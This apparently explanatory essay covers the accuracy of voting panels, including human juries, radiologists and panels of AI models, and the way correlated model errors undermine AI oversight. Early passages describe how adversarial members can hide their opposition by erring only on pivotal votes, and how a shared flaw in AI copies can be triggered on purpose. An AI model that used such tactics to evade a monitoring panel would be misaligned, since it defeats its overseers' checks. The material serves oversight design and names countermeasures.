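The two opponents can always vote wrongly only if they know the right answer. If they are only as well informed as their colleagues and each votes against their own judgment, the panel's accuracy is 0.894. If they can see the other votes first, accuracy falls to 0.867, because when the seven honest members split four to three, the opponents can combine those votes with their own evidence and make the less likely answer win.

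Opponents who know the right answer and can see the other votes cannot lower accuracy below 0.852, but they can hide their opposition. Their two votes can change the verdict only when the honest members split four to three, which happens in 14 percent of cases. If they vote wrongly in those cases and correctly in all others, the panel makes as many errors as before, but each opponent is right 86 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for each honest member. A designer who weighted votes by past accuracy would therefore give the opponents more influence. Secret, simultaneous votes make this strategy harder. A designer can also check whether an advisor's errors are concentrated in cases that one or two votes decided.

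### One flaw in every copy

The limit on the opposed share assumes that the same members are opposed in every case and that honest members err independently. A panel that uses several copies of one AI system may have no opponents in most cases and many in a few. Suppose some feature of a case makes every copy vote wrongly. If the system fills one of nine seats and the other members are independent with an accuracy of 0.8, the panel is right in such cases with probability 0.944. If it fills three seats, the probability falls to 0.655, and if it fills five, the panel is always wrong. Such cases may become more common than they were in the past, because someone who learns what triggers the flaw can produce them deliberately.

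A similar problem arises when a single source persuades every member. *Optimal size of majoritarian committees under persuasion* (Ghosh, Postl and Roy, 2017) studies committees whose members share a goal but hear from an informed, biased expert. It finds that the expert's influence typically harms larger committees more, and that the best size never exceeds five.

### Conflicting preferences

Some members disagree about what counts as a good result but are not trying to cause errors. *The Swing Voter's Curse with Adversarial Preferences* (Kim and Fey, 2005) adds voters who respond to the same facts in opposite ways. In a choice between two candidates, "matchers" want the one the facts favour and "nonmatchers" want the other. For example, supporters of a rival party who vote in an open primary may want the weaker candidate to win.

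In one of Kim and Fey's examples, 30 percent of voters always want A, 1 percent always want B, 35 percent (matchers) want the candidate the facts favour, and 34 percent (nonmatchers) want the other candidate. Only a tenth of voters know which candidate the facts favour. If the facts favour B, 64 percent of the electorate (A's partisans and the nonmatchers) would prefer A. But in one equilibrium the uninformed nonmatchers vote for B and nearly all the uninformed matchers abstain, so B wins with 50.07 percent of the vote.

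Better information removes this failure. Kim and Fey's condition implies that in a large electorate with these preferences, the full-information winner almost always wins if more than about 15 percent of voters know the facts.

Sourav Bhattacharya's *Preference Monotonicity and Information Aggregation in Elections* (2013) studies elections in which voters want different things. If stronger evidence for one state always moves overall support toward the same alternative, large elections reliably reach the result that fully informed voters would produce. This condition can fail if some voters support a policy on slight evidence of a problem, while others stop supporting it once the evidence is strong. Some equilibria then give the wrong result, however many people vote.

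Disagreement can also make members work harder. Zhao (2018), in *Heterogeneity and Unanimity*, finds that under a fixed voting rule, a more polarised committee gathers more information. If the designer can choose both the members and the rule, the best committee in this model requires a unanimous vote. One moderately biased member effectively decides, while all the others lean strongly the other way and supply the information.

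## Whether advisors should confer before voting

Advisors who have gathered their own evidence can vote separately or talk first. Discussion can help them share facts that only one of them knew and catch mistakes before the vote, but it can also lead the whole panel to adopt the same mistake.

### What discussion does to independence

Dietrich and Spiekermann point out that if advisors vote in secret after a discussion, their votes don't influence one another, even though the advisors did. What they said becomes another common cause of their votes, like a document they have all read. The votes can still be independent once we hold all the common causes fixed, including the discussion. The theorem that allows for misleading cases therefore still applies, and discussion matters by changing how accurate the advisors are on each case.

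Suppose advisors who don't confer are each independently right with probability 0.7. If they confer, a sound argument usually prevails and raises each advisor's accuracy to 0.9, but in 15 percent of cases a mistaken argument prevails and lowers it to 0.2.

| | One advisor | Majority of 3 | Majority of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without discussion | 0.700 | 0.784 | 0.901 |
| With discussion | 0.795 | 0.842 | 0.852 |

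Discussion makes every member more accurate and improves the panel of three, but it makes the panel of nine worse. Nine separate votes already cancel most individual errors, so better individual accuracy adds little, while a shared mistake misleads nearly the whole panel. With these accuracies, discussion helps a panel of nine only if it produces a shared mistake in fewer than 10 percent of cases, compared with about 22 percent for a panel of three.

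### Information cascades

Conferring is especially risky when advisors announce their verdicts one after another without giving their evidence. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, showed that even rational advisors may then disregard their own evidence. An *information cascade* begins when an advisor does best to follow the earlier verdicts, whatever the advisor's own evidence indicates.

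Suppose two answers are equally likely beforehand and each advisor's signal is right with probability 0.7. If the earlier verdicts and an advisor's own signal together leave the answers equally likely, the advisor follows their own signal. *How fragile are information cascades?* (Peres, Rácz and colleagues, 2017) studies a version with this rule. The first advisor announces their signal. The second does the same, even if their signal is the opposite, because the two signals then cancel out. The first two verdicts therefore reveal both signals.

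If those verdicts agree, the third advisor should join them even with an opposite signal, because two signals outweigh one. The third verdict then adds no information, so the fourth advisor and everyone after are in the same position as the third. If the first two verdicts disagree, they cancel out, and the third advisor is in the same position as the first.

Two advisors are both right with probability 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.09. A disagreement only postpones the cascade, so the sequence eventually locks onto the right answer with probability

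0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) = 0.49 / 0.58 = 0.845,

however long it runs. By comparison, the majority of nine secret votes is right with probability 0.901, and the majority of 25 with probability 0.983. If nine advisors speak in turn and the majority of their announced verdicts decides, accuracy is 0.840, slightly below the limit because there is a 3 percent chance that no cascade has started after eight verdicts. The figure of 0.845 also appeared earlier as the reliability of a two-vote margin. A cascade never rests on more than that, even if a hundred people in a row have agreed.

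In the original model, undecided advisors toss a coin. This makes the second verdict less informative and lowers the probability of a correct cascade to 0.753.

Cascades arise because advisors see each other's verdicts but not the evidence behind them. If the ninth advisor could see all eight earlier signals, they would be right with probability 0.901, and accuracy would keep rising for later advisors. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) draw this contrast in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*. They also cite evidence that patients refuse good kidneys for transplant because earlier patients in the queue refused them.

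A cascade rests on so little evidence that a small amount of new evidence can break it. In a calculation by Bikhchandani and colleagues, signals are right 75 percent of the time, and the 1,000th person is in a correct cascade with probability 0.81. Publishing an average of one extra signal per thousand people raises this probability to 0.86, and publishing an average of ten raises it to 0.98. A designer who suspects that a panel is just repeating its first speakers could therefore commission one new test and show everyone the result.

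Another remedy is to have some advisors ignore the earlier verdicts. Peres and colleagues prove that wrong cascades then eventually break, even if nobody knows which advisors these are. The best share of such advisors is inversely proportional to their position in the line. If signals are 70 percent accurate, their formula has about the first 24 advisors vote on their own signals alone, along with about a quarter of those near the hundredth place. The formula is designed for very long sequences, but in a panel of nine it would have every advisor vote on their own signal, as in a secret vote.

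### Who should speak first

If the most accurate advisor speaks first, the others may simply agree. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that this happens immediately with yes-or-no signals, and they suggest it may be better for the least accurate advisor to speak first. A well-informed advisor who speaks late is more likely to trust their own evidence and break a mistaken cascade of agreement.

But a panel that decides by majority may reach its decision before its best member votes. Alpern and Chen (2021), in *Optimizing Voting Order on Sequential Juries*, analyse panels of three whose members each vote for the answer they think more likely after hearing the earlier votes. With yes-or-no signals, the best member should vote second, because the first two votes then reveal both voters' signals. If those votes disagree, the third advisor casts the deciding vote knowing all three signals.

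| Accuracies | Best speaks first | Best speaks second | Best speaks last | Secret vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.800 | 0.826 | 0.826 | 0.826 |
| 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.868 | 0.868 |

In the first row, the best rule is a simple majority, and having the strongest advisor speak first wastes the other two advisors' signals. In the second row, the panel should follow the strongest advisor, but if that advisor speaks last, the other two can form a majority beforehand. Having the strongest advisor speak second gives the best result in both rows.

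Alpern and Chen's main theorem shows that when signals vary in strength, the advisor of middle ability should vote first, the ablest second and the weakest last. Voting in turn is more accurate than a secret vote when the three advisors' abilities differ widely, but less accurate when they are similar. If advisors also reveal their signals as they vote, the best order is from ablest to weakest. Among real courts, the ancient Sanhedrin went from junior to senior, while the United States Supreme Court goes from senior to junior. Alpern and Chen's results assume that everyone knows who is ablest and that signals are independent given the state, so a designer who is unsure of either should prefer a secret vote.

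### Experiments with human groups

Most experiments on social influence ask people for numerical estimates. The *spread* of these estimates is how much they differ from one another, and the *group's error* is how far their average is from the truth. Suppose the true figure is 130 and three people guess 70, 90 and 140. Their average is 100, so the group's error is 30. If each then moves halfway toward the average, the guesses become 85, 95 and 120. The spread has halved, but the average is still 100, and the range of guesses no longer includes the truth.

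Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, found much the same pattern in an experiment with 144 people. Participants answered each factual question five times. Between answers, some saw the average of the others' estimates, some saw all of them, and a control group saw none. Seeing others' estimates reduced their spread without reducing the group's error, and the truth tended to fall nearer the edge of the range. People also became more confident without becoming more accurate. The damage reported is mainly this loss of spread and misplaced confidence. Someone who takes agreement as a sign of accuracy would be misled, even if the group's average were no worse than before.

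Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, tested how a group's error depended on whose estimates its members could see. More than 1,300 people made estimates online and revised them twice, in networks of 40. In decentralised networks, where everyone had the same number of contacts, the group's average became more accurate even as individual estimates became more alike. In centralised networks, where everyone saw one central person's estimate, the average tended to move toward that estimate and often became less accurate.

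The three guesses above show how both results can arise. People whose first estimates were more accurate tended to revise them less. If the person who guessed 140 keeps that guess while the other two move halfway toward the average, the average rises to 107 and the group's error falls from 30 to 23. But if the person who guessed 70 is at the centre and the others move halfway toward that guess, the average falls to 85 and the error rises to 45.

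In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2018) asked a live audience of 5,180 people general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People answered alone, then agreed on an answer in groups of five, then gave revised individual answers. The average of the groups' agreed answers was much more accurate than the average of the original individual answers. Even the average of four agreed answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual ones.

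Splitting advisors into separate groups can keep the benefits of discussion while limiting how far a mistake spreads. Suppose the nine advisors in the first example split into three groups of three. Each group confers separately and reports its majority verdict, which is right with probability 0.842. If the groups' discussions go wrong independently, a majority of the three groups is right with probability 0.933, compared with 0.901 for nine advisors who don't confer and 0.852 for nine who confer together. The gain would be smaller if the discussions went wrong because of evidence the groups shared.

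These experiments tested estimates of quantities, and a yes-or-no panel may behave differently. The closest evidence for verdicts is Goeree and Yariv's experiment, described earlier, in which free discussion helped groups of nine use their private signals. Each member had evidence that nobody else had seen, so they had new information to share.

### Debate among AI models

Copies of one AI model that read the same question have no private evidence to share. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tested whether debate helps them anyway. Five copies of a model each answered a question, then read some or all of the others' answers and answered again, for two, three or five rounds. The paper compared a majority vote on the final answers with a majority vote on the first answers.

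In Choi and colleagues' comparison across seven sets of questions, voting without debate had an average accuracy of 0.769 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.724 for Llama-3.1-8B. Even the best form of debate, chosen after seeing the results, reached only 0.738 and 0.699. Single copies of the models averaged about 0.72 and 0.62. On arithmetic, voting without debate raised Qwen's accuracy from 0.81 to 0.99, but accuracy was only 0.67 after five rounds of debate in which every copy saw all the others' answers.

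Choi and colleagues explain this with a model much like Berg's urn. Each copy's belief is like an urn with, say, seven balls for the right answer and three for the wrong one. After the first round, each copy adds a ball for every answer it sees, including its own. On average, 3.5 of the five new balls are for the right answer, so the expected share of right balls is (7 + 3.5)/15 = 0.7, the same as before. This makes the share a *martingale*, a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. Debate moves each copy's belief up or down, but under these assumptions it doesn't improve accuracy on average.

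The panel's majority can still become less accurate, because the copies have all seen the same answers and so tend to err together. In this example, its accuracy falls from 0.837 before debate to 0.826 after one round. If each urn starts with only 0.7 and 0.3 of a ball, so that the copies are easily swayed, accuracy falls to 0.780.

The crucial assumption is that a copy counts answers without judging the arguments for them. If copies could recognise a correct argument, right answers would attract more support than wrong ones and accuracy would rise. Choi and colleagues simulated this ability by letting any copy that had reached the correct answer keep it. Qwen's average accuracy after five rounds then rose to 0.829, but the method requires knowing the correct answer in advance. Two practical substitutes, which favoured the previous round's majority, raised the accuracy of two-round debate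 to about 0.763, still slightly below plain voting.

Debate sometimes did better than voting. When the copies of Qwen played different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, the best form of debate scored 0.842 on professional medicine questions, against 0.824 for voting. Choi and colleagues tested mostly small models from 2024, so their results are weak evidence about newer models that can check an argument at length.

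### Juries that check reasoning

In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) had newer models find the faulty steps in 200 long solutions to competition mathematics problems, which human experts had already marked. Each juror first listed the errors it found without seeing the other lists. The jurors then argued over the lists. A moderator that couldn't see the solution chose who spoke next and wrote the final verdict.

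The scores below, which run from 0 to 100, combine the share of faulty steps a jury finds with the share of sound steps it leaves alone. If either share is low, the score drops sharply.

| Jury | Best juror | Majority vote on each step | Every step that any juror flags | Deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five large open-weight models | 69.4 | 59.3 | 79.3 | 80.2 |
| Five smaller open-weight models | 65.4 | 54.9 | 79.4 | 80.8 |
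| Four frontier models, without GPT-5.4 | 73.7 | 70.5 | 82.0 | 81.7 |
| The same four with GPT-5.4 | 83.9 | 75.0 | 81.5 | 84.4 |

Deliberation beat the best juror by 11 to 15 points in the open-weight juries, but pooling the jurors' separate lists without discussion gave almost the same improvement. Across six juries, deliberation scored higher than pooling in four and lower in two. When GPT-5.4 was on the jury, deliberation scored only half a point more than GPT-5.4 alone, well within the margin of error.

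Majority voting did badly because the jurors missed many errors but raised few false alarms. In the jury of smaller models, each juror found between about a third and a half of the faulty steps, and they seldom found the same ones. Requiring three of five to flag a step therefore discarded most of the correct findings. One juror's flag should be enough for this task (a threshold of one, in the terms of the section on thresholds), so the poor result for majority voting doesn't by itself show that discussion is better than voting.

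There is some evidence that discussion added more than a lower threshold would have. Wang and colleagues found that three copies of one open-weight model caught 78.6 percent of the faulty steps after deliberating, compared with 74.1 percent when the copies' separate lists were pooled, with about the same share of false alarms. But deliberation uses many more model calls, and they did not test whether using the same computation to produce more separate lists would have caught as many errors.

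### When discussion is likely to help

Discussion helps most when one advisor has a document or test result that the others lack, or when advisors can recognise a good point they had missed. For example, a juror may overlook a false step in a proof but see the error once another juror quotes it.

Conferring helps least when errors are mostly random slips, as in the arithmetic questions, because separate votes already remove them. It is most dangerous when advisors cannot judge the arguments and defer to the majority or to whoever is most confident or senior. It can also do harm when answers can be checked, as when the copies of Qwen abandoned correct sums. For conferring to improve accuracy, advisors must check the arguments, and those who are right must be less likely to change their answers than those who are wrong.

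### Procedures for conferring

Recording secret verdicts before anyone speaks preserves the independent votes. The cascade calculation supports this, and in *Reasoning Jury* most of the jurors' improvement came at this stage. But nearly all the experiments above began with separate answers, so they don't show how much worse a group does when it skips that step.

Advisors can then share evidence before opinions, by listing what they observed, how they know it and what would count against it. The case for this order is mainly theoretical. In the cascade model, accuracy keeps improving as people share signals, but soon stops improving if they share verdicts instead. Goeree and Yariv's experiment shows that people often share simple signals honestly, but it didn't test whether sharing evidence first works better than sharing opinions first. Large panels can also confer in separate small groups.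 Navajas and colleagues provide direct evidence that this improves accuracy, but only for numerical estimates.

Finally, advisors can vote again in secret. This stops the last votes from influencing one another, but it cannot undo a mistake that the discussion has spread. A designer can also compare the secret votes from before and after the discussion to measure whether conferring works. On cases with known answers, the designer counts how many wrong majorities the discussion corrected and how many right ones it spoiled. If it corrected eight and spoiled five, the designer needs more test cases, because even if discussion were equally likely to correct or spoil a majority, at least eight of the 13 changes would be corrections 29 percent of the time.

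## Testing a panel against its best member, with results from human experts

A designer can compare votes before and after a discussion to see whether conferring helped, but this doesn't show whether the panel is worth having. A panel that is more accurate than its average member may still be less accurate than its best one, and following one good advisor takes fewer resources than convening nine.

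### Collecting the evidence

The designer starts with cases that have known answers and resemble those the panel will decide. Unusually easy test cases hide shared errors, while unusually hard ones can make the panel look worse than it will be in ordinary use. The answers must come from outside the panel. If a hospital records only the cancers its own readers found, the readers will seem to have missed none.

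Each member then gives a verdict on every case before seeing anyone else's. If members confer first, the records won't show how well the best member would have done alone, because some of that member's correct verdicts may have come from a colleague.

Next, the designer splits the cases at random into two halves, chooses the best member on one half and compares that member with the panel on the other. Using the same cases for both purposes would inflate the best member's score, because that member was chosen partly for being lucky on them. Suppose nine advisors are each right 80 percent of the time and their errors follow the one-factor normal model with a latent correlation of 0.58. Their majority is right 85 percent of the time, five points better than any of them. But on 100 cases, the highest of the nine individual scores also averages about 85 percent, so a comparison on those cases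 would hide almost all of the panel's advantage. On new cases, the top scorer's expected score is still 80 percent.

Any weights or thresholds must come from the first half too, or the panel will have the same unfair advantage. The first half also has to be large enough to identify the best member. If two advisors with independent errors have accuracies of 0.85 and 0.80, the weaker one will score higher on a test of 100 cases about 18 percent of the time, and the panel will then be compared with the weaker advisor, which is too easy a test. Swapping the halves and averaging the two results uses all the cases.

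The designer should also count the cases on which every member is wrong. If there are 60 in 1,000, no rule that always sides with at least one member can be right on more than 94 percent of the cases. With this count, a designer can avoid adjusting weights and thresholds when the panel needs new evidence or a different kind of member.

To judge whether that count is high, the designer needs an *independence baseline*, which is the result to expect if the same members erred independently. It must be computed separately for each level of difficulty. Suppose three advisors each have an accuracy of 0.95 on 500 easy cases and 0.65 on 500 hard ones:

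| Baseline for three advisors | All three wrong, out of 1,000 | Majority right |
|---|---|---|
| From the average accuracy of 0.8 | 8 | 89.6% |
| Computed within each level of difficulty | 21.5 | 85.6% |

If all three are wrong on 40 cases, they make five times as many joint errors as independence would produce under the first baseline, and about twice as many under the second. The difference between the baselines comes from mixing easy and hard cases. But 40 is about four standard deviations above the second baseline of 21.5, so these advisors probably share some other source of error, such as the same training. If members differ in accuracy, the designer multiplies their individual error rates within each difficulty level. Defining the levels by how many members erred would hide the shared errors the baseline is meant to reveal.

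A designer can instead count splits. Sasahara and colleagues use *dissent deficit* to mean any shortfall in splits that remains after allowing for difficulty and unequal accuracy. They warn that nobody has yet worked out how to measure the strength of the dependence from the size of this deficit.

The designer should repeat the test when the cases or the members change. A new version of an AI member counts as a new member, since its errors may fall on different cases.

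### Comparing the panel and the best member case by case

Suppose the half kept for the comparison has 1,000 cases, with these results:

| | Best member right | Best member wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel right | 820 | 45 | 865 |
| Panel wrong | 30 | 105 | 135 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

The panel is right on 86.5 percent of cases and the best member on 85 percent. Only the 75 cases on which one is right and the other wrong affect the difference. If b is the number that only the panel gets right, c the number that only the best member gets right, and N the total, then

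gain = (b − c)/N, with standard error √[b + c − (b − c)²/N] / N.

The gain is 15/1,000, or 1.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.86 points. A 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about −0.2 to 3.2 points. This includes zero, so the test hasn't established that the panel is better. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired records, treats the 75 cases as coin tosses and leads to the same conclusion. A fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as 45 to 30 about 11 percent of the time.

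The result doesn't show that the panel and its best member are equally good either. The interval includes a gain of three points, which would be worth having in many settings. If the true gain is 1.5 points and the two disagree on 7.5 percent of cases, the designer needs about 2,600 cases for an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

When the panel and the best member judge the same cases, neither can get an easier set by chance. Comparing their totals as if they came from separate sets of cases would ignore this and make the interval nearly twice as wide, from about −1.6 to 4.6 points.

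Pairing also means the designer needs correct answers only for the 75 cases on which the panel and the best member disagree, since the others leave the gain unchanged. This makes the comparison much cheaper if each answer requires an expensive investigation. When the two kinds of error do different amounts of harm, the designer should make the comparison separately for good and bad proposals.

### When nobody learns the answers

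Even if a panel never finds out whether it was right, its votes show the most that pooling could have helped. If the panel disagrees with the member whom the designer would otherwise follow on 1 percent of cases, its accuracy can differ from that member's by at most one percentage point. But the votes don't show who was right in those cases. In the example above, the designer could count the 75 disagreements without learning that the panel was right in 45 of them.

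Agreement can also help to rank the members. If advisors i and j err independently, they agree with probability

½ + 2(pᵢ − ½)(pⱼ − ½).

When members are mostly right, the most accurate one therefore agrees most often with the others. For members with accuracies of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, the average rates of agreement with the other two are 0.62, 0.60 and 0.56. Shared errors can reverse this ranking, because two copies of a mediocre system always agree with each other.

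The statistician Bruce Spencer (2006), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, uses agreement to estimate accuracy itself. If two advisors are equally accurate and err independently, they agree with probability a = p² + (1 − p)². Solving for p gives

p = ½[1 ± √(2a − 1)].

An agreement rate of 0.82 is equally consistent with an accuracy of 0.9 or 0.1, and only outside knowledge can rule out the lower figure. Even the higher figure is usually an overestimate. Two advisors who always agree would get an estimated accuracy of 100 percent, however often they were wrong together. Spencer shows that the formula tends to overstate an advisor's accuracy if the errors are independent or positively related and the second advisor is at least as accurate as the first, so it is useful as a rough upper limit.

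### Radiologists and other doctors

Medicine has produced some of the best evidence on human panels, because many doctors can read the same image separately and later events often show who was right. *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* (Wolf, Krause and colleagues, 2015) used 16,813 readings by 101 American radiologists of 182 mammograms, the X-rays used to screen for breast cancer. In each reading, a radiologist decided whether to recall the woman for further tests.

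Wolf and colleagues formed groups of up to 15 radiologists at random, 2,500 times for each size, and worked out what each group would have decided under three rules. The first was a simple majority. Under the second, the group recalled a woman if the share of votes for recall reached a threshold, set halfway between the radiologists' average recall rates for women with and without cancer. The third added log-odds weights to the votes. For the last two rules, they set the thresholds and weights on half the mammograms and tested them on the other half.

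Larger groups found more cancers and also raised fewer false alarms, which a single reader cannot achieve just by recalling more or fewer women. Most of the gain came by a group size of nine. Wolf and colleagues also adjusted the threshold to favour one aim or the other. The table gives their results for groups of five, along with the figures for a majority of five independent readers who each have the average radiologist's recall rates:

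| | Women with cancer recalled | Women without cancer recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Average radiologist | 76.2% | 33.6% |
| Five, threshold set to find more cancers | 86.1% | about 34% |
| Five, threshold set to reduce false alarms | about 76% | 22.6% |
| Majority of five independent readers | 90.9% | 21.4% |

Five independent readers would have done better on both measures at once than the real groups did on either. So the radiologists must often have erred on the same mammograms, though these figures don't show how often this happened because some images were harder for everyone. Even so, finding ten more cancers per hundred with about the same share of false alarms is a large improvement.

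All three rules also beat the best radiologist in the group on average, at every group size tested. Weighted voting did slightly better than the unweighted threshold, which was more accurate than a simple majority. But the radiologists read the images as a test, not in their clinics. The data also didn't allow a comparison with the usual European procedure, in which two radiologists read each mammogram separately and discuss those they disagree about. Because readers' time is expensive, Wolf and colleagues suggest starting with two readers and calling on a larger panel only when they disagree.

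An average over random groups can hide the groups in which the best doctor beat the panel. Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2016), in *Boosting medical diagnostics by pooling independent judgments*, looked for these groups in data on breast and skin cancer. The study, described in the Max Planck Society's *Diagnoses*, covered more than 20,000 diagnoses by over 140 doctors and tested majority voting and a rule that follows the most confident doctor. Pooling beat the best doctor only when the doctors were about equally accurate, and it did worse than the best doctor when their accuracies differed too much. This held for different group sizes and for best doctors of different ability, as we would expect from the condition on members' odds. The breast cancer readings appear to be the same ones Wolf and colleagues used, so the two papers shouldn't count as separate confirmations that pooling helps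 in mammography.

Similar results from spine images make the pattern more convincing. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* pooled readings of X-rays in one study and magnetic resonance images in another. In both, adding readers detected more abnormal cases and cleared more normal ones. Groups again beat their best reader only when the readers performed similarly. A designer who knows nothing about individual accuracy can't pick out the best reader, and should therefore pool, since pooling beats the average reader.

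In *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019) compared groups of doctors with individual physicians on written cases from an online project. Each doctor had listed possible diagnoses, and the researchers combined each group's lists into one weighted list. Groups as small as two were more accurate than individual physicians, and accuracy rose with group size up to nine. Groups of nonspecialists also did better than individual specialists working on cases in their own specialty. This result is useful for a clinic that cannot reach a specialist, but it doesn't show that a group beats its own best member.

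### One human reader and one AI system

A panel can also mix people and AI systems. Van Winkel, Peters and colleagues (2025), in *AI as an independent second reader*, tested this on 42,236 mammograms from the Dutch national screening programme, each read by two radiologists. They ran an AI system on the same images and simulated replacing one of the radiologists with it.

The study used Dutch cancer registry data, with four years of follow-up, to determine who had cancer. Screening had detected 291 cancers, another 102 were found between screening rounds, and 187 were found later, for a total of 580. If the study had counted only the cancers that screening detected, two radiologists would have had a perfect detection rate, and the AI system could not have improved on it.

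| | Two radiologists | One radiologist and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 1,244 (2.9%) | 2,112 (5.0%) |
| Of the 291 cancers detected at screening | 291 | 282 |

The mixed pair missed nine cancers that the two radiologists had found, but it flagged 67 that doctors found only later. The share of the 580 cancers flagged rose by 8.4 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 5.7 to 11.2). Some of the cancers that the AI system flagged and the radiologists missed were serious by the time doctors found them. Compared with cancers detected at screening, they were more often invasive or larger than 20 millimetres.

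The mixed pair also recalled 868 more women, or about 18 for every additional cancer flagged. This makes the comparison hard to interpret, because two radiologists would also have found more cancers if they had recalled 5 percent of women instead of 2.9 percent. Wolf and colleagues avoided this problem by holding the rate of false alarms roughly constant. The Dutch study was also a simulation on past images, so it cannot show whether further tests would have confirmed a cancer that appeared years later. Van Winkel and colleagues conclude that a screening programme would need an effective way to settle disagreements between the radiologist and the AI system.

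AuntMinnie's *Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading* reports on a Swedish study led by Karin Dembrower, in which one radiologist with an AI system performed on a par with two radiologists and gave fewer false positives overall. AI alone was also on a par with two radiologists, so a clinic considering a radiologist-AI pair should compare it with both AI alone and its current procedure.

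### Judges and juries

Courts rarely learn whether a verdict was correct. DNA evidence sometimes shows that a jury was wrong, but cases with such evidence are not typical. Spencer therefore compared juries' verdicts with judges' opinions, using a study of 290 criminal trials in four American jurisdictions in 2000 and 2001. Judges in the study had said how they would have decided each case without a jury. They agreed with the jury in 77 percent of trials. Given how often judges and juries convicted, unrelated verdicts would have matched 62 percent of the time. A much larger study by Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel in the 1950s had found 80 percent agreement.

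The agreement formula turns these rates into jury accuracies of 87 and 89 percent. These estimates are probably too high, because judge and jury saw much the same evidence and could be misled together. The first figure would also fall to 82 percent if the judges were ten points more accurate than the juries. Both figures exclude trials with hung juries.

Agreement also depended strongly on the evidence. In part of the Kalven and Zeisel data, judge and jury agreed in 91 percent of cases that the judge called clear and 59 percent of those the judge called close. Spencer used ratings of the strength of evidence in the newer trials to fit a model that estimates both kinds of error:

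| | Jury | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 83% | 88% |
| Innocent defendants convicted | 25% | 37% |
| Guilty defendants acquitted | 14% | 2% |

The five-point difference in overall accuracy between judges and juries has a standard error of five points, so there is no clear evidence that either was better. The judges acquitted fewer guilty defendants, and this difference is about three times its standard error. The juries seem to have convicted fewer innocent defendants, but that difference could be due to chance. A jury may require stronger proof than a judge does, in which case much of the difference comes from the threshold and not from the number of people deciding. The judge is a trained professional outside the panel, so the study doesn't compare a jury with its own best member.

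These estimates assume that the judge's and jury's verdicts are independent once the true answer and the ratings of the evidence are fixed. That assumption fails when false testimony convinces both. The researchers also chose two of the four jurisdictions because their juries often failed to reach a verdict, so the trials don't represent American courts in general. Spencer offers the figures as a reason for more studies, not as a basis for changing the courts.

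### Six jurors or twelve

In the 1970s, the United States Supreme Court allowed juries of fewer than twelve if they performed no differently from full-sized ones. Saks and Marti (1997), in *Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Jury Size*, combined 17 studies of juries of six and twelve, covering 2,061 juries and about 15,000 jurors, and found that larger juries were more likely to include members of minority groups. This is expected under random selection, because a group that makes up 10 percent of the jury pool will be absent from 53 percent of juries of six but only 28 percent of juries of twelve. So a smaller jury is more likely to lack someone who would notice what the others overlook.

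Florida Tech's *Larger Juries Serve Justice*, a summary of this research, adds that larger juries remember testimony more accurately, deliberate longer, and deadlock more often, but reach fewer wrong verdicts. The last claim is the hardest to test because it requires cases with a known correct verdict. Mock trials can provide these, but the experiment cannot detect an effect of jury size if the evidence is so one-sided that nearly every jury agrees.

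Real trials provide weaker evidence. *Six-Member and Twelve-Member Juries* discusses a study of more than 650 civil cases in New Jersey, in which the share of verdicts for the plaintiff differed by less than two percentage points between the two sizes. But the lawyers had chosen the jury size, so the two groups of cases may have differed from the start. The sample was also small enough that, even with random assignment, equal groups and plaintiffs winning about half the time, the margin of error on the difference would have been nearly eight points. Equal shares of verdicts also wouldn't show equal accuracy, because two kinds of jury can favour plaintiffs equally often while one is wrong much more often.

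## How panels of AI models have performed, and what follows for oversight

Language models can judge thousands of cases cheaply, so researchers have tested panels of them on far more cases than any jury or group of doctors could read. In an encouraging early study, *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) had three smaller models from different companies grade other models' answers. Across six datasets, the panel outperformed GPT-4, then one of the strongest single judges, at less than a seventh of the cost. A panel that outperforms an outside model may still be less accurate than its own best member, and several later studies have compared panels with their best members.

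### Models that share mistakes

Models from different companies often choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of more than 350 models. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard of multiple-choice tests, two models that both missed a question picked the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if their errors were random. On a second leaderboard, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, shared more wrong answers. More accurate models also shared more wrong answers, even when their companies and designs differed. One pair from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on more than 99 percent of the questions both missed.

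This measure differs from phi because two models might err together no more often than chance and still choose the same wrong option whenever both are wrong, which makes plurality voting less accurate.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure similarity by how much two models agree beyond what their accuracies alone would produce:

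similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The full version also uses the probability each model assigns to each option. For plain yes-or-no votes by equally accurate advisors, the formula gives phi.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group that came from other developers. Models in the more accurate groups were more similar to each other. Models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty explains little of the trend. These were openly available models from early 2025 or before, and the trend may not continue. If it does, replacing every member of a panel with a better model will make each vote more accurate but the votes less independent.

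### Nine judges worth about two votes

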